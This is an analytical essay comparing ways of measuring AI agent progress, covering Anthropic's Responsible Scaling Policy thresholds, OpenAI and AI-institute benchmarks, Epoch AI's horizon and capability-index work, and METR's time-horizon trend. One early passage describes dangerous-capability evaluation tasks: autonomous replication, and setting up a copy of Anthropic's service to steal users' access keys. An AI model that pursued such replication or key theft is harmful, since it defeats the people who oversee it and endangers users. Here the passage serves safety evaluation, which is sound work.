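The oldest of these uses of human time is in the first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 19 September 2023. The policy listed the abilities that would oblige the company to take stronger precautions, called ASL-3. One was an early ability to survive and replicate without human help, which Anthropic planned to test with tasks that a domain expert, though not a world-class one, could complete in "roughly 2–8 hours".

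A model would pass a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts, and would reach the threshold if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic allowed the model about $1,000 of computation per attempt, which it equated to eight hours of an expert's time.

Anthropic's rule combined a task length with a 50% success rate 18 months before METR's paper. But Anthropic fixed the length and asked whether a model succeeded often enough, while METR fixes the success rate and solves for the length. Anthropic's test gives only a yes or no answer, so it doesn't show how quickly models are approaching the threshold.

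Anthropic's 50% was also much easier to reach than METR's. If a model succeeds in a fraction p of its runs, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is 1 − (1 − p)^10, which is one half when p is about 7%. On METR's curve with a slope of 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 17 minutes would succeed 7% of the time on a four-hour task. If the tasks were all about equally hard for it, that model would be at Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic chose the lenient rule because it thought a developer could easily improve a model that succeeded 10% of the time.

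METR, then called ARC Evals, advised on this threshold. Anthropic wrote in the policy that it would design the tests with ARC Evals' advice and consult it when calibrating their difficulty to 2–8 expert hours. When it announced the policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for its expertise "particularly regarding evaluations for autonomous capabilities". The documents do not show who first suggested counting expert hours, but either way, the policy is poor evidence that labs were arriving at task length as a measure without METR's help.

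Anthropic's hours were estimates too. It listed five placeholder tasks and said it planned to test human performance on them more carefully. One was to set up a copy of Anthropic's own service in order to steal users' access keys. The o1 tests include a similar task, which the UK institute took from METR, with an expert time of one hour, while Anthropic's range started at two. All four models the institute tested on it succeeded at least once in ten runs. The two versions may differ in difficulty, but setting a safety threshold at a given number of hours requires timing people first.

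In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a LessWrong discussion, readers and Anthropic staff disagreed over whether Anthropic's threshold meant success on the five listed tasks or on 2–8 hour tasks in general. Anthropic had replaced the placeholder tasks in its latest tests without changing the policy. It defended the new tests as a stronger assessment of the 2–8 hour benchmark but admitted that the policy had been ambiguous.

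Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), effective 15 October, still used expert hours but gave them less importance. The ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2–8 hours became a checkpoint that would prompt more testing and faster preparation instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it no longer believed this level of ability required ASL-3 precautions. The new threshold was the ability to automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

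### Other units of difficulty

Labs had several alternatives to counting hours. OpenAI used money in SWE-Lancer, a February 2025 benchmark of freelance software jobs that values each task at what the client paid. Price has an advantage over hours because it reflects how scarce the necessary skill is as well as how long the job takes. That may be why economic value predicted deep research's success better than time did, and it partly meets Byrnes's objection to ranking tasks by time alone. Clients also set prices for their own reasons, so nobody has to hire annotators.

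Freelance prices change for reasons unrelated to difficulty, such as a client's hurry or wages in the freelancer's country. If AI becomes good at a kind of job, the price of that job will probably fall, and a benchmark built on new prices would understate the progress. A price scale also could not have covered GPT-2, because nobody pays a freelancer for two seconds of work.

OpenAI's MLE-bench, from 2024, enters agents in past machine learning contests from the website Kaggle and awards them the medals their scores would have won. Medals measure the quality of the work, unlike a pass or fail grade, and the human results come from people who were competing to win. But a medal depends on who else entered, so a bronze in a crowded contest may take more skill than a gold in an obscure one. Contestants may also have spent anywhere from an evening to two months on their entries. Once an agent wins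 gold in every contest, medals can't measure further improvement.

The American institute's tests of o1 on machine learning problems had a similar weakness. The institute scored the starting solution as 0% and the best human result as 100%. o1 averaged 48%, and the best of the other models averaged 49%. Readers can use these scores to compare models on the same problems, but can't tell from them what a person who scored 48% could do, or how much harder it is to reach 60%.

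The UK institute rated its hacking tasks by skill level. Level 1 is a technical non-expert, level 2 an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience, and level 3 a practitioner with three to ten years. The scale goes up to level 6, a well-resourced nation state. This suits a government that wants to know which attackers a model could assist. Hours would be a poor measure of that, since an expert may do in ten minutes what a novice could not do in a month. But the levels are only a ranking. Nobody can say whether the step from level 1 to level 2 is as large as the step from level 2 to level 3, so the levels can't give a doubling time.

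Google DeepMind estimated how much expert help a model would need to finish a task that it could not finish alone. This is most useful when every model fails every long task, as in the UK institute's May 2024 tests, because the amount of help needed shows which models nearly succeeded and which never got started, and a pass rate of zero does not. However, an expert has to work through the task again for each new model. METR times people once per task and can reuse the result for every model it tests, so a long series of tests takes much less work.

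Anthropic did adopt a unit with a growth rate, but it measured inputs. Its 2024 policy defined dramatic acceleration using effective compute, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in methods. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, multiplying 4.2 for extra computation, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. Two years of such growth in one year would cross the threshold. Effective compute needs no human baselines and can be calculated for any period with records, but it does not show what a model can do. The factor of 3 was also an informal estimate.

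### Why none of them published a horizon

The two institutes' short history is a good explanation for why they did not find a trend. The models in the British agent tests of o1 came out between 20 June and 5 December 2024. On METR's original trend, the horizon would have grown by about three-quarters in those 168 days. Differences between individual models were large enough to hide such a change, and the newest model, o1, did slightly worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the institute's short tasks and clearly worse on its long ones. An institute that started in 2024 would have had to go back and test older models, as METR did.

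This explains OpenAI's case much less well. OpenAI had built the longest series of well-known models and could presumably still run those it had withdrawn from the public. SWE-bench would have been too hard for the earliest models, but OpenAI could have measured a trend from GPT-4 onwards. It would have had to hold the scaffold constant, because GPT-4's score on an easier version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the scaffold. That takes careful work but is easier than recruiting hundreds of people for timed attempts.

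OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted to make forecasts, so lack of interest is not the reason either. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), its safety policy, promised forecasts of how risks would develop, so that the company would have time to prepare safeguards. Anthropic committed to making internal forecasts of its models' abilities before each training run. But OpenAI had no scale for forecasting autonomy. The framework defined medium autonomy by examples such as completing a job from the freelance site Fiverr, high autonomy as open-ended machine learning work on a company's real code, and critical autonomy as surviving and replicating in the wild. It did not mention hours. OpenAI used the SWE-bench time bands to check a dataset, and nobody there seems to have publicly connected them with the promise to forecast.

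Secrecy makes all this harder to judge. In May 2024 the UK institute identified its models only by colours such as Purple and Blue, so only its own staff could have placed them on a timeline. OpenAI's deep research tasks were internal. Any of these bodies may have drawn a trend for its own use, but an unpublished chart would not have helped outside forecasters. The two institutes also had a reason to avoid ranking companies that gave them early access to models, whereas METR routinely published such rankings. In their joint report, the institutes warned that their comparison "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities".

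The UK institute AISI eventually published its own doubling times for hacking tasks in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, but by then METR's chart was well known, and AISI compared its results with METR's.

OpenAI was therefore the most likely of these organizations to produce a substitute without METR's help. It had the staff, the models and a stated reason to forecast, and by February 2025 it was plotting success against hours of human time. But that month it reported that economic value was the better predictor, and it released a benchmark that valued tasks in dollars. A long-run trend published by OpenAI in 2025 might well have had money on the vertical axis instead of time.

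## Epoch AI's parallel work

The research institute Epoch AI was the independent organization most likely to have measured AI agents by task length if METR had not. Epoch publishes data and forecasts about AI, including how much computation, or compute, goes into training models, what companies spend on it, and how models score on benchmarks. Before METR's paper, Epoch researchers had studied two quantities they called horizons, neither of which was a length of human working time.

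Epoch AI based its early forecasts on compute. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* treats compute as the most important driver of progress, and *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* reports that compute predicts scores on language benchmarks fairly well once models have made some progress on them. These studies used compute where METR used release date, so a forecaster relying on them had to project spending and chip prices before arriving at a year.

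### The horizon length hypothesis

In Cotra's formula for training compute, the effective horizon length H multiplies everything else. In *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, an Epoch researcher examined whether H works as a multiplier in practice. The hypothesis is that the compute needed to learn a task grows with the task's horizon length and with the size of the model, with the same size exponent for all tasks. Someone balancing a pole on one hand gets feedback within a fraction of a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years. Running the company could have a horizon 100 million times as long, and under the hypothesis the training compute would rise accordingly.

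Developers can get around this by first training a model on a different task and transferring what it learned, or by training it on progressively harder versions of the same task. Either way, the model does most of its learning where feedback is quick and needs only a little data from the long task. Language models already learn this way. In the main phase of training they get feedback on every word they predict, and afterwards they learn from people's judgements of whole answers. Putting the long task's horizon straight into the formula would therefore overestimate the cost of training.

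The Epoch researcher suggested fixing this by splitting training into phases and applying the hypothesis to each one separately, but had not tested the idea. Even for direct training, the evidence was mixed. Theory suggested that the data a model needs should grow in proportion to its size, an exponent of 1, and the most careful measurement for language models matched this. Other published exponents were very different. A reader calculated that exponents between 0.3 and 1.6 would put the data needed for transformative AI anywhere from about 10^7 to 10^24 examples.

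The researcher replied that the exponent was probably 1 and that determining H was the harder problem. Measuring it takes so many careful training runs that only a handful of organizations could do it, and even OpenAI had made mistakes in such experiments. Estimates made by thinking about the task tend to be too high, because people who learn to run a company, for example, probably get much of their useful feedback long before the company succeeds or fails. The researcher concluded that the hypothesis could offer qualitative insight but not a forecast, and warned that the evidence was weak.

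METR's horizon avoids this problem because measuring it requires no knowledge of how the model was trained. Timing people on tasks is expensive but much easier than finding out how long a feedback loop a training run needs. The study shows that Epoch's interest in horizons concerned the cost of training, and that this work had stalled. It is not evidence that Epoch had considered task length and dismissed it, because Epoch's researcher had rejected a different quantity with a similar name.

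### The Direct Approach

Epoch's other horizon is a length of text. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) defined a model's k-performance as how much of its output an expert must see to tell it reliably from a human's. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a chess program from another grandmaster. Nearly all games end sooner than that, so the program must play about as well as a grandmaster or better. The converse doesn't hold, because a program that plays far better than any human is easy to spot. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treated their results as an upper limit on the compute required.

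The attraction of the method, which Epoch named the Direct Approach, is that it derives k from a number developers already track. A language model's training loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because human text is not fully predictable. The rest, d, is the average evidence per token that the text came from the model and not from a person. Published scaling laws describe how d shrinks as models and their training data grow:

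d = A/N^α + B/M^β

N is the number of parameters, M is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. A judge who starts undecided and stops at 90% confidence must reach odds of 9 to 1, a logarithm of about 2.2. One judgement in ten will end at the wrong answer, so the average evidence gathered is 0.8 × 2.2, or about 1.76. The expected amount of text is then roughly

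k = s × 1.76/d

where s is the factor by which a human judge is slower than a perfect one. If d is 0.01, a perfect judge needs about 176 tokens, and a human who is 50 times slower needs 8,800. Halving d doubles k.

Barnett and Besiroglu plotted k against training compute and marked the lengths of a tweet, a short blog post, a scientific manuscript and a book. The chart looks much like METR's, with a length that grows steadily as models improve, but its curves are predictions from a formula, and the human factor s was a guess. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring s with an experiment in which volunteers would reveal a text word by word and stop once they were 90% sure who had written it. Epoch still had no reliable data on s when it later built a forecast on the method, the *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, so it took s from a poll of its own staff. The median was 53, and the middle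 70% of the distribution ran from about 10 to 290. The poll also set the k that would count as transformative, at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, based on the length of a scientific paper. The default settings gave a median arrival date of 2029 for transformative AI, which Epoch did not present as its considered view.

The Direct Approach is only loosely about task length, because a short text can take a very long time to produce. Epoch put the average scientific paper at 5,600 tokens, or about 4,200 words. Someone typing 40 words a minute could copy that out in under two hours, but the research may have taken a year. A reader made nearly this point in a comment on *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Barnett's informal account of the method, observing that the equations that describe reality are short but take long reasoning to find. Barnett wanted to learn when models could think reliably over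 long sequences, which is close to what METR later measured, but thought the framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. Turning the Direct Approach into METR's measure would have meant replacing text with tasks, indistinguishability with success, and a staff poll with timed human attempts.

### Epoch's response to METR's chart

After March 2025, Epoch AI both used and criticized METR's measure. In the essay *Where's my ten-minute AGI?*, it asked why people still wrote their own emails, most of which take far less than an hour, if models could do hour-long tasks.

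Its main answer was that a horizon holds only for the kind of task used to measure it. Tamay Besiroglu, who had worked on the Direct Approach, had applied a similar analysis to chess and found that programs of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, and today's would have horizons of decades. The calculation relied on a speculative link between chess ratings and thinking time, but it illustrates that a long horizon in one field need not mean much in others. Conversely, the best AI systems solved only a little over 40% of the simple computer tasks in a benchmark called OSWorld, while people solved about 73%, taking a median of 112 seconds.

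METR addressed the question in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025). It found that horizons for operating a computer were far shorter than in other fields, about two years behind, but had a similar doubling time. Doubling times ranged from about three months on a set of competition mathematics problems to about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software. Growth was exponential or slightly faster in every field METR examined. Epoch was therefore right about the level of the horizon, but the exponential pattern also held outside software.

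Epoch's second complaint was about reliability. Many real jobs need a success rate of 95% or more, far above the 50% and 80% METR used. If METR's curve holds at 99%, the best horizon falls from an hour at 50% to about 36 seconds, though METR had too little data at such high success rates to confirm this. The people METR timed succeeded at only about half of the hour-long tasks, which makes 99% look like an unfair standard. Epoch thought its objection still held, because many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or METR's pay scheme. But this also weakens any comparison with human reliability, since nobody knows how often motivated experts would have succeeded.

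Epoch's last objection was that the tasks in real work are bundled together. An AI can write a polite email reply in seconds, but it doesn't know whether the user wants the job on offer, when they are free, or what they discussed with the sender last week. Giving it this information could mean recording private conversations. METR had tried to allow for differences between tests and real work by rating its tasks on 16 factors that make real work messier, such as a changing environment or the lack of automatic scoring. Epoch's objection went further, because the missing information often isn't part of any single task.

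Epoch accepted METR's main finding, the seven-month doubling time, as evidence of exponential progress on the kind of software tasks that benchmarks usually contain. It objected to reading the chart as showing that AI could do most things a person does in an hour, and doubted that METR's researchers believed that.

Epoch was also using human time to describe other benchmarks. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) argued that the benchmark mainly tests simple bug fixes, because OpenAI had estimated that about 90% of its tasks would take under an hour. Only three tasks had an estimate above four hours. Brand and Denain also noted METR's finding that the estimates were too optimistic. Engineers recruited by METR took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks rated at under 15 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the whole set, but the spread shows that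 a time scale built from OpenAI's ratings alone would have been unreliable. Brand and Denain used the ratings to explain what the benchmark covered and did not compute a horizon from them.

Epoch did not set up a rival series of time horizons either. On its benchmark page *METR Time Horizons*, it writes, "We source time horizons directly from METR's own analysis." Epoch runs many other benchmarks itself, so it chose to rely on METR where METR already had the tasks and the human times.

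### One scale from many benchmarks

Epoch AI did build a different measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it launched in the second half of 2025. Like METR's time horizon, the index responds to the short useful life of benchmarks, which Epoch puts at one to three years. It combines many benchmarks so that harder ones take over when easier ones stop being informative. At launch it drew on nearly 40, according to *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

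Merging benchmarks makes sense only if they measure something in common. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and the correlation was nearly as high between different subjects as within the same subject, so a model that does well on mathematics usually does well on coding and science too.

The statistics belong to item response theory, from which METR also borrowed. In its simplest form, the expected score of a model is

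score = σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer estimates all three from a table of scores with many gaps.

A made-up example shows how the stitching works. Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard, and the easy one's difficulty is set at 0. Model A scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its ability is 0. Model B scores 88% on it, so its ability is 2. B also scores 27% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 3. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so its ability is 4. Models A and C have never taken the same test, but B's two results put them on the same scale.

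METR's curve has the same form as Epoch's, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Epoch infers difficulty from the models' own scores instead of human times, so it can use almost any published result, but the resulting numbers have no unit. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calls the absolute values meaningless by themselves.

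The leading score has risen steadily since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year, against 6 for models without this ability. Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported on 11 November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, ahead of the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Six days later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied that record. Epoch also gave both leading models and four others tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*, a shortfall that the score of 174 does not show.

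### How closely the index follows METR's horizons

When the index launched, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's horizon. At a growth rate of 14 points a year, that implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's estimate of 131 days for the period since 2023. The match is partly luck, because that period includes the slower years before reasoning models.

The rule of five points per doubling also works fairly well for individual models. The table applies it to Epoch's mid-2026 index values, starting from GPT-5.

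| Model | Epoch's index | Horizon implied by the rule | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 44 minutes | 55 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 91 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | (starting point) | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 4.6 hours | about 12 hours |

The first three estimates are within 25% of METR's figures, although METR changed its task collection over this period. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is far off, which may be because the model was unusually good at long software tasks or because METR's estimate was too high, as METR suspected. GPT-6 Astra's later score of 169 would imply about 32 hours, not far from the working week that METR's November update suggested, but this comparison is loose because both organizations had changed their methods by then.

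Aigazine's *Epoch Data Shows Gemini 3 Pro Leads with 4.9-Hour Time Horizon* reports that Epoch's own conversion had an R² of 0.92, so the index accounted for 92% of the variation in METR's results. This is weak evidence that the index is a good guide to which of two models released in the same month is better, because both measures have risen for years, and any two quantities that rise steadily together will correlate strongly.

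Epoch treats the two measures as separate evidence of the same change. Its 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, found faster progress in both, apparently because of reasoning models. But the measures agree only loosely. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that progress on the index sped up by 90% in April 2024 and on the horizon by 40% in October, which Epoch calls consistent. A critic, in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, suggests that both may share a measurement flaw, because developers shape their models to do well on benchmarks. Epoch's 2026 report gives this worry some support. Three of its four measures sped up, and those three were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train on the results. The fourth, a set of machine learning puzzles that allows a model only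 five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch had only about a year of earlier data to compare it with.

### Substitute or complement

Epoch's index would probably have appeared without METR, because it was meant to deal with saturated benchmarks, did not use METR's data at launch, and grew out of research that Google DeepMind supported. It meets two of the three requirements for a comparable substitute, since it compares models from many companies and goes back far enough to show a growth rate, but it does not express ability in human time.

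Adding that unit afterwards would have been hard without METR's horizons. The conversion of five points to a doubling comes from them, and Epoch would otherwise have had to time people on tasks at several points along its scale. When Epoch's staff introduced the index, they called it the better guide to general progress but "an abstract number", and said they were working on translating it into something easier to interpret, with METR's horizons as one candidate.

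Since then, the index has been most useful to METR's readers for filling gaps in METR's series. For example, Epoch scored Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, two of the models missing from that series, at 155.9 and 158.7. Anthropic now publishes its own version of the index, which adds internal benchmarks. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch, converts those scores into time horizons. The demand for such conversions suggests that readers learn something from hours that they can't get from points.

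Epoch was therefore mainly a complement to METR. It could have replaced part of METR's running series, and in late 2025 it would have given forecasters a rate of progress measured in points. Besiroglu's chess analysis also suggests that people close to Epoch could work with horizons quickly once they had seen the idea. But nothing Epoch published before March 2025 suggests that it planned to measure how long tasks take people, and its research was moving toward other topics. Even in late 2026, six of the ten newest items on its publications list were about chips, data centres or computing costs.

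## Whether others could have rebuilt the trend from other data

By the end of 2024, most of the data needed to estimate a task-length trend were publicly available from sources other than METR. OpenAI had published time ratings for 500 programming tasks, a public repository listed which models had solved which of them, and many other benchmarks had public scores. If those data yield roughly METR's trend, METR's own data were replaceable, and its absence would have delayed forecasters by little more than the time it took someone to think of the calculation. METR and several others have since tried versions of this calculation.

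### The cost of METR's data

Timing people took a lot of labor. Kwa and colleagues used 2,529 hours of human attempts. Nearly all of those hours went into 558 attempts at the longer tasks, averaging about four and a half hours each, and only 286 of those attempts succeeded. METR recorded the contractors' screens and audio to prevent cheating. METR's own staff did the 66 shortest tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the ordinary set-up adds seconds of overhead, too much for a question that takes two seconds to answer.

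The paper values an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours. At that rate the baselines cost about $363,000, or nearly $1,300 for each success on a longer task. METR's advert for people to take the timed tests, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour, which would put the total between $253,000 and $632,000.

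The other costs are harder to estimate. METR offered outside task writers $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task. If METR had bought all 104 longer tasks this way and they averaged three hours, it would have paid about $94,000. The computing took roughly 52,000 hours on an H100, the standard Nvidia AI chip of the period, which would cost $130,000 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. Staff probably cost the most. Collecting the baselines for the longer tasks took several researcher-years, and three researcher-years at an assumed $300,000 each would add $900,000. The total is about $1.5 million, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

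Any of the likely substitutes could have afforded that. OpenAI's chief executive has said that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and the British government started the taskforce that became its AI institute with £100 million.

Time was a bigger obstacle than money. METR was asking the public for tasks that would take a professional over two hours, and ideally some that would take over 20, before March 2024, at least a year before its paper came out. One hobbyist who wrote METR a 20-hour task found the writing fairly easy and spent most of the effort on meeting METR's format requirements and on finding and managing a tester. METR's staff say it is hard to design many such tasks, especially when each one needs long human attempts. A rival starting from nothing in March 2025 would probably have needed about a year as well, unless it used existing data.

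### METR's own attempt with public data

Kwa and colleagues tried that shortcut to check their main result. They took the published results of six models on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's cleaned set of real bug reports, and replaced each of OpenAI's time bands with the geometric mean of its two ends. A task rated at 15 minutes to an hour counted as 30 minutes, and one rated at one to four hours counted as two hours. The shortest band has no natural lower end, but their figure of 3.9 minutes for it implies that they used a lower end of one minute. They then fitted the same type of curve they had used for their own tasks.

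| Model | 50% horizon on METR's tasks | 50% horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

The horizons also grew exponentially on the public data, but they doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for the 2024 models on METR's tasks. The two sets of tasks give similar horizons for o1, the strongest model, but the horizons for the two weakest models differ by a factor of seven or eight.

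OpenAI's ratings of the easy tasks are the likely cause. On the four tasks METR checked from the shortest band, its contractors took about 33 minutes on average, not the assumed 3.9. On two tasks from the one-to-four-hour band, they took about 132 minutes, close to the assumed 120. The gap between the easy and hard tasks is therefore five doublings of human time by OpenAI's ratings but only two by METR's timings. Judging by these six tasks, a model that progresses from the easy tasks to the hard ones appears to gain two and a half times as many doublings as it should, which is more than enough to shorten the doubling time from 143 days to 70.

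Part of the mismatch comes from OpenAI's assumption that the engineer already knows the code. On a few issues from one of METR's software projects, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. In one case, a contractor took 81 minutes for a fix that took a maintainer five. The models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but not the maintainers'. The models failed all of about 30 runs on a task that maintainers finished in under five minutes, which was to write simple comments in ten files.

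Such errors affect METR's main trend less because its tasks cover a far wider range of lengths. An eightfold error in the times of the easiest tasks is three doublings, which is most of the five doublings between easy and hard tasks on SWE-bench Verified but less than a quarter of the thirteen or more in METR's collection.

### What a forecaster would have concluded in late 2024

Someone who did the SWE-bench calculation in December 2024, just after o1 came out, would have predicted that AI would reach a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in May 2026. This assumes a starting horizon of 51 minutes, which is 7.6 doublings short of a working month, and 70 days per doubling. METR's long-run trend gave a central estimate of mid-2029 for the same event.

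If the leading models could finish week-long tasks in November 2026 and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they should reach tasks that take a working month about two doublings later, in mid-2027. That would make the date from the public data about a year too early and METR's headline forecast about two years too late. Kwa and colleagues also gave a faster scenario, based only on the 2024 and 2025 models, which put about half the probability on late 2026 and 2027. That scenario has been the most accurate so far, although the latest measurements use different tasks.

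However, the forecaster would have had little reason to trust the May 2026 date. A line from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to o1 gives a doubling every 73 days, but stopping at the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives 91 days, so a single model changes the doubling time by a quarter. The whole record covers thirteen months, and the people who submitted results used different scaffolds.

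METR's researchers had the same problem with their own data. Using only the longer tasks and models released since 2023, they found that horizons doubled about every six months. When they kept only the 2024 models, the doubling time fell to about three months. They concluded that no extrapolation from this data would be robust, so they wrote the 66 very short tasks. On those, GPT-2 passed 40%, GPT-3 65% and GPT-3.5 95%. On the longer software tasks, GPT-3 passed none and GPT-3.5 about 1%, so without the short tasks they would have had nothing to plot before GPT-4.

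The short tasks did not have to be very good. According to METR, it hardly matters whether GPT-2's horizon is half a second or three seconds, because the slope of the trend stays similar. On a line drawn only through GPT-2 and o3, the horizon would double every 5.4 months if GPT-2's were half a second and every 6.7 months if it were three seconds. A line fitted through a dozen models would change less. METR even considers its short tasks worse than some existing easy benchmarks, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. An outsider could have timed a few people on one of those instead, but only someone who wanted to compare GPT-2 with a 2025 agent would have had a reason to.

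### Horizons from a single score

Four months after its paper, METR showed that horizons can be estimated from little data. It chose nine existing benchmarks for which it could estimate human completion times, and calculated horizons from published scores. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage for each model. For these, METR assumed that every doubling of task length divides an agent's odds of success by about 1.8, the average on METR's own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce the observed score.

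Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of 15-minute, one-hour and four-hour tasks. An agent that scores 50% has a horizon of one hour, however much each doubling of task length reduces its odds of success. An agent that scores 70% has a horizon of 3.3 hours if each doubling divides those odds by 1.8, but 2.4 hours if the true factor is 3.3. The error from assuming the wrong factor grows as the score moves away from 50%. When METR tried the method on its own tasks, the results were usually within 25% of the original horizons and always within a factor of two.

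The estimates of how long the tasks take people were just as improvised. For one set of competition mathematics problems, Thomas Kwa, a lead author on the original paper, attempted 28 questions and got 24 right. For a set of programming puzzles, Kwa used rough figures from preparing for job interviews: 8 minutes for an easy puzzle, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. Even so, the horizons on science questions, mathematics contests and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes in 2025 and doubled every two to six months. Someone else calculated horizons on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems. They were almost four times as long as METR's but doubled at a similar rate, about every five months.

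So once the idea was public, one person could produce a plausible trend without timing anyone else. But the figure of 1.8 came from METR's data and is too low for the programming puzzles, so the shortcut greatly overstated the horizon of OpenAI's o4-mini there. Human time, or a stand-in for it such as price, also doesn't predict models' success well on every benchmark. The length of a video barely affects whether models can answer questions about it. On SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's set of freelance jobs, METR found no significant link between a job's price and o1's success, and thought a horizon measured in dollars would probably be meaningless. If OpenAI had published a trend in money instead of time, it might have been able to plot only the share of the fees its models earned.

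Outsiders also estimate the horizons of new models before METR publishes them. In February 2026 one analyst added four benchmarks to Epoch AI's index, related the result to METR's horizons for eight earlier models, and predicted the horizons of GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The analyst first predicted a much longer horizon for Opus, largely because of its score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. Later that month Google published scores for Gemini 3.1 Pro that made those puzzles look easier, and the refitted estimate was slightly longer for Codex. Such estimates are available a few weeks sooner than METR's, but they still depend on METR's earlier horizons.

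### Whether horizons add anything to accuracy

One critic saw the success of these shortcuts as a weakness of the measure. The critic recovered the exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy on METR's tasks, without considering which tasks it had passed. This calculation would assign the same horizon to a model that passed the long tasks and failed the short ones as to an equally accurate model that did the reverse. The critic suspected that the trend follows almost automatically from assuming a logistic curve.

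METR staff replied that the trend does not depend on the logistic curve. One of them fitted a deliberately crude straight line instead and got the same exponential growth. According to METR, the method does need tasks whose lengths span several orders of magnitude. Using a logarithmic scale for time matters more than the choice of curve, but it does not guarantee the trend either. A model that solves one more task than its predecessor stays on the trend only if it is released at the right time.

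The critic is right that accuracy ranks models nearly as well as the time horizon on one fixed set of tasks. All the extra information in the horizon comes from how long the tasks take humans. In a July note on measures of model ability, METR (2026) gave two advantages of tying scores to human effort: people can interpret the result, and if an agent's horizon were stable across tasks, they could predict its performance on a new task without testing it. The second advantage holds only partly, because horizons differ so much between fields. Still, an accuracy score of 60% on METR's collection gives no basis for predicting performance on a task outside it.

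The fitting method was therefore the easiest part of METR's work to replace. Anyone with task lengths and success rates could have drawn a similar chart, but the task lengths were scarce.

### Fourteen tasks

The same critic pointed out that METR had few tasks of the lengths that mattered most. During 2025 the leading models' horizons rose from about one hour to more than four, but METR's original collection had only 14 tasks of one to four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of its runs on tasks of one to two hours and none on the six tasks of two to four hours. Those six were mostly hacking challenges, and Anthropic may have avoided training its models to hack for safety reasons. METR had also published descriptions of the tasks, so a lab could train its models on similar ones, on purpose or not, and one or two more passes would noticeably lengthen the horizon.

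METR conceded much of this in its January 2026 note on the measure's limits. It said that it had done the least work that would give a sufficiently robust result, because writing and timing tasks were both "super expensive". It had enough tasks at first, but the shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. One of its researchers had also noted that the lengths of most longer tasks were estimated, not timed, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent speed-up of 2025. METR defended the six-year slope, since random errors in the human times had little effect on it, and advised against caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the last.

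OpenAI's public set has 42 tasks rated at one to four hours, three times as many as METR's. But they all come from a dozen Python projects, so they are much less varied, and nobody had timed people on more than a couple of them. Later attempts to add long tasks have shown how quickly such data stop being useful for measuring models. For example, METR and Epoch AI built MirrorCode, in which a model has to recreate an existing program from scratch, and models seem to have partly mastered it while it was still in development.

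### The UK institute's cyber series

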